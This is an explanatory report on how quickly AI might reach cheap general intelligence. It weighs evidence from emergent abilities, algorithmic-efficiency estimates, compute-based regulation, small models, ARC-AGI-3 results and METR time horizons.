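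Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough, are perhaps the closest match to Byrnes's scenario. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, could superconduct at around that limit. The next year a related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. So a field can make little progress for decades, partly because researchers are looking in the wrong place, and then advance very quickly. But the record was for a single property, and general intelligence is a much broader achievement.

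Jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Eleven of those 16 trends had a jump equal to more than a century of progress. None of the six trends that measured how well a product does its main job had one.

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in two AI trends. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in recognising photographs did not fall by that much either when a neural network called AlexNet won a competition in 2012, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with. This is evidence against enormous jumps in AI. But ten years of progress is a very large jump when a field is moving fast, and an advance worth two years could already catch governments unprepared.

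### The distance from a slow mind to a brilliant one

Another argument for a sudden takeoff is that the brains of the least and most intelligent people have almost the same design, so the gap between them must be tiny on the scale of possible minds. AI should therefore cross that gap almost as soon as it reaches the level of the least intelligent people.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) suggests that harmful mutations might explain much of the difference in intelligence between people. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, since it already has nearly everything it needs to go fast. Someone who has just built their first car, which does two miles an hour, is still far from having a rocket car.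 A less intelligent person could likewise have the same excellent design as a genius, but with more faults, while an AI at that person's level might have a poor design with no faults.

This is a good reply to the argument from human similarity, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide for AI. It also doesn't answer Byrnes's related point about chimpanzees. People differ from chimpanzees in design, and evolution made the change in a short time. In the comments on her post, Grace accepted that if there was little evolutionary pressure for intelligence, the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human should also be small, at least roughly. Even then, we wouldn't know how long researchers would take to cover that distance.

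### Abrupt abilities in language models

Existing systems provide better evidence about sudden abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply.

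In another example, GPT-3 failed a test even at its largest size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance after about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, without a major change in architecture, so the researchers had mistaken a lack of scale for a possible design flaw.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5^5). At 80% accuracy per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. As the model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

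Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the jumps in its scores became smooth curves. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that the smaller ones had been doing slightly better than chance all along. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

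Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar on six tasks, where their models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers while scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that nobody could use this to predict when the scores would rise. And sometimes an all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a program with one wrong line may be useless.

Later work suggests that some of the jumps are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls to a threshold, and that the threshold remains even when the abilities are scored on a smoother scale.

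Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add, starting from hundreds of different random settings, and tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't, with few in between, even under a smoother score. But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size, as companies usually do because of the expense, could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had been rising gradually. They could also give up on a method that would have worked on the next try.

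The same thing happens within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied fifty small language models, ten at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. The ability typically appeared within a short stretch of training, at a different time in each model and usually earlier in larger ones. It appeared when the model learned which earlier words to look back at (its attention patterns). When the researchers took a model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after, most of the ability appeared at once. Their largest model had only 410 million parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

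These jumps occur in individual abilities, while a model's overall performance changes much more smoothly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best test scores developers could get from a given amount of training compute. On four of six tests, limits estimated from earlier models also held for later ones. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes steady overall progress with some unpredictable abilities, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are.

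A general intelligence needs many abilities. If each appears at its own random time, the intelligence will improve gradually. It would appear suddenly only if most of the abilities depended on the same missing piece, as Byrnes believes they do on his "simple(ish) core". The language-model experiments don't show whether such a piece exists.

### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to answer people who say that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI. Nobody had proved the conjecture, despite a million-dollar prize. He wrote that the proof might be enormously complicated, but it might also be short and just hard to find.

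On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also records checks of a version from 25 November that is more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines.

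The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of how simple its idea is. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 13 million lines to write a computer-checked proof of a theorem that mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. A short proof can also depend on much earlier work. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen statements without proof. So it is too early to tell whether Byrnes guessed right about an elegant proof.

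This history partly supports both Byrnes and Greenblatt. A famous problem went unsolved for 167 years, and then the public learned of a solution one day and its confirmation the next. Byrnes can fairly say that the long failure didn't mean the solution was out of reach. But the first version was enormous and came from a leading AI company, and a much more compact one followed. Greenblatt expects the same order for AGI. Outsiders saw the two versions only five days apart.

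In Alpöge's own account, the progress was less sudden. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes months of work with Claude and a list of mathematical steps from October to 16 November. Only the people involved could see this progress.

The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis has a weakness, because mathematicians can be one gap away from a proof and have no theorem, while an AI design with one part missing might still be useful enough to sell. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether AGI is more like a proof or an ordinary product, and the comparison can't settle that.

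The proof does count against another of Byrnes's expectations. He wrote in 2025 that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to Google or a programmer's editor, and that people would discover the new kind of AI. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If language models can contribute this much to mathematics, they may also help find a better learning algorithm, possibly much sooner. Byrnes allowed for this possibility but said it wouldn't change his concern, which is about what happens after the discovery.

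### Rules based on training compute

If Byrnes is right about compute, many AI rules would miss the most dangerous system. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. One RTX 4090 running for a year does about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of that threshold. Ten H100s running for two weeks do about 1/800 of it. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

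A threshold low enough to cover Byrnes's scenario would also cover language models that could barely do arithmetic, because training compute is a useful sign of danger only while everyone uses similar methods. The version of GPT-3 that had just become able to add three-digit numbers took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly twice what Byrnes expects AGI to need.

Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. If so, knowing where every large data centre was and what it was running would make governments only slightly safer. On Greenblatt's view, such monitoring would be much more useful, because the first dangerous systems would need large clusters. Regulators could find those clusters, and might have a year or more before everyone else could afford to use the method.

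The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a stricter approach in November 2025. Under its draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Byrnes's ten H100s would still be below both limits. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and that ban could apply to his scenario. The institute acknowledged that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that governments didn't yet have the political will for it.

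Byrnes doubts that any ban on research would work. He thinks progress toward AGI depends on researchers who test ideas on very small models and publish the results. Inspectors can look for a data centre, but this work needs little more than an ordinary computer, and its importance may become clear only afterwards. He points out that when the United States tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway, and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

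He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace these models with something more powerful. Those researchers can say that they dislike language models too, and present their own work as the safer alternative.

Governments could limit hardware instead, by capping the speed or memory of the computers that people may own. To set the cap, they would need to know how little computing power AGI requires. If it needs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes's estimate suggests, a cap could allow most laptops and ban the best gaming cards. If Yudkowsky is right that a 1995 home computer could be enough, the cap would have to ban practically every computer and phone on sale. People could also connect many permitted machines, although slow connections would make them harder to use as one. A limit on new chips would not affect those already sold, and Byrnes expects that when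 AGI arrives there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

Testing would also be harder. Regulators usually learn what a model can do by examining it before or after its release, but in Byrnes's scenario there might be no release before superintelligence. A system that keeps learning, as people do, might also fail a test one week and work out the answer the next. Byrnes thinks a group with a long lead could deliberately slow down to run safety tests if it kept the algorithm secret, but he expects this to gain months at best. He therefore wants researchers to develop ways to control and test brain-like AI now, while that approach still looks irrelevant.

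## How fast the cost of a given AI ability has fallen

If much more efficient designs exist and people can find them, the training compute needed for any fixed ability should keep falling. It has fallen a long way for language models, but researchers disagree about how fast it fell and how much of the drop came from better designs.

To measure the fall, researchers pick a test score and record how much training compute models needed to reach it in different years. If a 2020 model needed 10^22 FLOP and a 2022 model reached the same score with 10^21, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training text can also produce it.

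The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well models predict what comes next in two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so it fell nearly threefold a year.

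Anson Ho has since raised the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives Ho's best guess as tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This includes the training that companies do after a model has learned to predict text.

The range is so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, which means an estimate can depend on just a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 240-million-fold (5^12) a year.

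In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed for a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. One reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore easily be more efficient than these two without being much better than the best methods of the time.

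### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, which they put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the way a network keeps track of word order. Most changes cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to a newer type of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

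They explain most of the difference by two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. One was the 2017 switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was Chinchilla scaling, which in 2022 replaced a rule that had led developers to train large models on too little text.

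Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7 and everything else by about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might have cut it by a factor of only 20, less than chips improved in the same time.

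The usual measurement can therefore show progress when nobody has invented anything. In an example from Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), a company switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only makes its models bigger. If the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times as large at 2025 sizes as at 2018 sizes, the company seems to have made a tenfold algorithmic gain after 2018, though its algorithm hasn't changed.

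*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C is a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Doubling A then always raises capability as much as doubling T. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises.

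Large gains are still possible on modest hardware. An RTX 4090 gaming card does 10^16 FLOP in about two minutes. Ten H100s running for two weeks, which is what Byrnes expects AGI to need, do nearly as much computation as Gundlach's typical 2023 model. So a small group can already use most of the gains of the past decade, but it can't count on a further gain every year unless its compute grows too.

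The 3,360 figure also relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the relevant scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

### Better text and better engineering

Byrnes thinks changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Companies also work constantly to use more of their chips' capacity, but they can't use more than 100% of it. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining improvement to better training data.

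Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit, so the match doesn't confirm it.

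Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by training many combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the 2019 text, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

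That is far below threefold a year, partly because their models were too small to benefit fully from some changes. They also think careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse material. They left out text written by other AI models and by paid experts, both of which companies now use heavily.

One reader thought Byrnes had defined efficiency too narrowly because he counts training that rewards a model for correct answers as a new ability instead of a saving. The reader argued that if this training lets a small model do as well as a much larger one without it, the training has saved compute. Epoch AI has estimated that this saving was about tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. However, running these models takes more compute because they write out long solutions before they answer.

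None of these measurements compares a language model with a brain. The fall in training compute shows that earlier language models were wasteful, which Byrnes already believes. To show that the brain is wasteful too, someone would need to build a system that has the full range of human abilities and takes clearly less compute to train than the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in a lifetime.

### Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude

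A 10,000-fold reduction in GPT-4's training compute would leave about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could do in under ten months. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, this reduction would take log(10,000) / log(3) = 4 / 0.477, or about 8.4 years. If it fell tenfold each year, it would take 4 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in 2023, a single gaming card could train a model as good as GPT-4 by 2031 at the slower rate, or by 2027 at the faster one.

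| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to save a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3 | 35 |
| Patel and Han: small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues: 2012–2023 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Epoch AI: best guess in 2026 | 10 | 4 |
| MIRI: highest figure, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2.2 |

The compute needed for a given ability cannot keep falling at a constant rate forever. If it fell tenfold a year, training GPT-4 would take less than a single operation after 26 years. There must be a minimum, but nobody knows whether it is four or fourteen orders of magnitude down.

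Progress could slow long before it reaches the floor. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains also came from ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and money or electricity will eventually limit that growth. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that everyone else would then improve more slowly than the leaders.

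Progress could also speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find a different kind of method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against predicting future progress from past progress. AI systems may also take over the research. Ho expects a lack of compute to hold them back, but still sees about a 15% chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year once AI research is automated.

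The step 3 design might not appear in any of these trends, because they track improvements to one family of methods and the design may belong to another.

### A tiny network that solves puzzles

A small system that does well could be better evidence for step 3 than a trend, provided that its ability is general and it didn't learn from the output of a much larger model. The ability has to be general because even a pocket calculator beats every mathematician at long division. A small system that learned from a much larger model shows that such a system can exist, but not that anyone could have found it using little compute.

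*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only two layers and about 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The model solves ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The network starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serves as notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and its current guess, and then revises the guess. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it can repeat this process up to 16 times. Because it uses the same two layers every time, it can do a long calculation with very few parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It did better than most large language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5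 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and learned from only about 1,000 examples per task. It used two networks working at different speeds, an idea its designers took from the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two networks with one and got better results, so the brain-like arrangement can't have been what made the method work. The organisers of the ARC Prize had already found that repeatedly revising answers mattered much more than that arrangement. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about ten later papers on such networks, and they don't all explain the repetition in the same way. One treats it as a search for a stable state, and another as the gradual improvement of a policy.

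The way the network trains limits what we can conclude from its scores. It trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the puzzles' answers, and on many recoloured and rotated copies. It also learns a separate label for each puzzle, which *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) calls identity conditioning. The network therefore needs more training before it can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, whereas a person can look at one and start working on it.

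The Tiny Recursive Model passes the test about larger models, since it learned from puzzles and not from a language model's answers. It clearly fails the test of generality, because it can't read a sentence, and a version trained on coloured grids can't do Sudoku. The large models it beat could also translate, write programs and explain their answers, so the size comparison isn't between two ways of doing the same job.

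### Small language models

Small language models, by contrast, have far more general abilities than a puzzle solver. One model can answer questions about law and chemistry and also write code. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best freely available models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects.

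It is much less clear that anyone could have produced these models without larger ones. Many developers use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. But somebody had to train BERT first, and estimates of a small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

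Even nanochat depended indirectly on another large language model. It was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the program that selected the pages was trained on that model's ratings. This dependence is much weaker than distillation, because people wrote the pages.

Distillation probably also explains much of the fall in the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, but prices also depend on competition and the cost of chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both influences by looking only at models that anyone can run and dividing out hardware improvements, which leaves a gain of about threefold a year. Byrnes accepts this figure and thinks the gain comes mostly from distillation, because small models improve when the largest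 models they learn from improve.

These models do support part of step 3, because they show that a fairly general ability can run on a home computer, regardless of the resources needed to find it.

### Who is looking for a cheaper design

Learning from less data has proved harder than learning with less compute. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that language models have become much more data-efficient in the last few years, and thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. Some researchers have made progress by using more compute. *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training*, by sdpmas, describes a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. This helps a company that has run out of text, but not someone with modest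 hardware.

Several new companies want to do better. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company may replace gradient descent, the method of small corrections by which nearly all neural networks learn. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion. It had no product at the time, and the work its founders described was new software for running Nvidia's chips. They said that getting even 10% more out of each chip would be very valuable, which may be true, but that gain is far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

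Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has a more modest target of 100 times less data. Tworek also wants models that keep learning from experience after their initial training.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is much more secretive. Sutskever says its research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions" (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). By July 2026 the company was worth about $32 billion but had given no public demonstration in two years. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) calls it perhaps the most enigmatic startup in the industry. Nvidia invested that July after seeing some of the secret research. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

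Nvidia's investment is meant to give Safe Superintelligence ten times as much compute within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever said the company had research worth scaling up. This looks more like Greenblatt's picture, in which a new method first appears on a large cluster, than like Byrnes's small team with ten chips. But a company with a very efficient method would probably want more chips too.

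AMI Labs builds on more published work. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started the company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, as Becher (2026) explains in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Its approach is to predict a compressed summary of what will happen next, which avoids using computation on details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

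LeCun and collaborators at Meta and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, used this approach in LeWorldModel. It has about 15 million parameters and learns directly from images. French Tech Journal reports that it plans actions 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large general-purpose models. By October 2026, five researchers at the company AMI had also written a paper about a stack of such predictors, in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. LeWorldModel doesn't need a larger model to teach it, but like the Tiny Recursive Model, it is narrow. It can predict what will happen in a scene and plan what to do there, but it can't hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

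## How close the strongest AI systems are to general intelligence

The cheap systems described so far either do one kind of job or owe much of their ability to larger models. The systems that come closest to the full range of human abilities are the most expensive, so general intelligence at any cost and general intelligence on a small group's budget are separate thresholds. Companies might reach the first, with the largest data centres in the world, long before anyone could reach the second. The four-step argument is about cheap AGI, but nearly all the evidence about how close AI has come concerns expensive systems.

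### Learning unfamiliar games

General intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, which is hard to test in a model trained on most of the web. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability and released it in March 2026. It is a set of 135 simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win.

A model's score on each level is (human actions / model's actions)², capped at 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If the model needs 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for any length of time before each one.

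People with no preparation solved every game. The best model scored 0.37% in March. The newest models were still below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, but scores then rose very quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
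| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last two rows are from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. (An earlier figure for Fable 5.2, from November, was 79%.)

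In the standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long. People can remember their earlier moves, so the adapted scores seem fairer to compare with human scores. But according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

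With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. In one sense, the model was more data-efficient than people, because it learned each game from less experience of it. But it could do this only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

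The run that scored 99.9% was also expensive, at $18,817. ARC Prize used one of its non-public sets of games, and since 25 of the 135 games are public, that set can't have had more than 110. The model therefore cost at least $171 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it, so the model cost roughly ten times as much as a person. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. The model's price is about 250,000 times that, but it also covers chips, staff and profit, so we can't infer a difference in energy use from it.

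ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

### Whether eight months is sudden

The scoring formula makes steady progress look abrupt. A model that takes four times as many actions as a person scores about 6%. If later models halve that number twice, the score rises to 25% and then to 100%. This resembles the effect Schaeffer and colleagues found in arithmetic tests, though it probably isn't the main explanation here. ARC Prize observed that once a strong model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so most of the rise must have come from understanding more games.

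Scores also depended on the test setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and the 38.3% in the table comes from a later test that OpenAI ran itself. Between July and September, the best score by an OpenAI model rose eightfold on the standard setup but less than threefold on the adapted one.

Some of the improvement may also have come from training on similar puzzles, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game built from common rules, Opus 5 output the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than its predecessor in another game that combined rules in a less familiar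 way.

Even so, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a noticeable step change, and a government that started drafting a law in March would hardly have finished its consultation by November. But the public could follow the progress on a chart, which might not exist in Byrnes's scenario. In July, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the line on the chart were extended, models would master the games by the end of the year.

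### Longer pieces of work

A game takes a person minutes, but most jobs involve much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times people with professional experience on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

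The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the model itself is usually several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

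Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds and that GPT-4's was 4 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

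METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

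Companies' own work is messier than METR's original tasks, which come with full instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore at most a few hours, although a model had already reached 12 hours on METR's tests in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps are growing, because success on real work at 80% reliability has risen much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart. That is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI can replace employees. But OpenAI's success rate had doubled since March, when it was 23%.

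Reliability is a separate problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that software isn't general intelligence.

He points out that a model that completes 16-hour programming tasks half the time may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models' ratings to decide which work counted as led by Claude. People still supervised the work.

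METR's researchers tried to measure the effect as outsiders, by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their main finding, that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports their best guess, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

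The two findings are consistent only if AI also helps a lot with work that people lead. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times (1 / 0.74). Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that most of the gain so far has come from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

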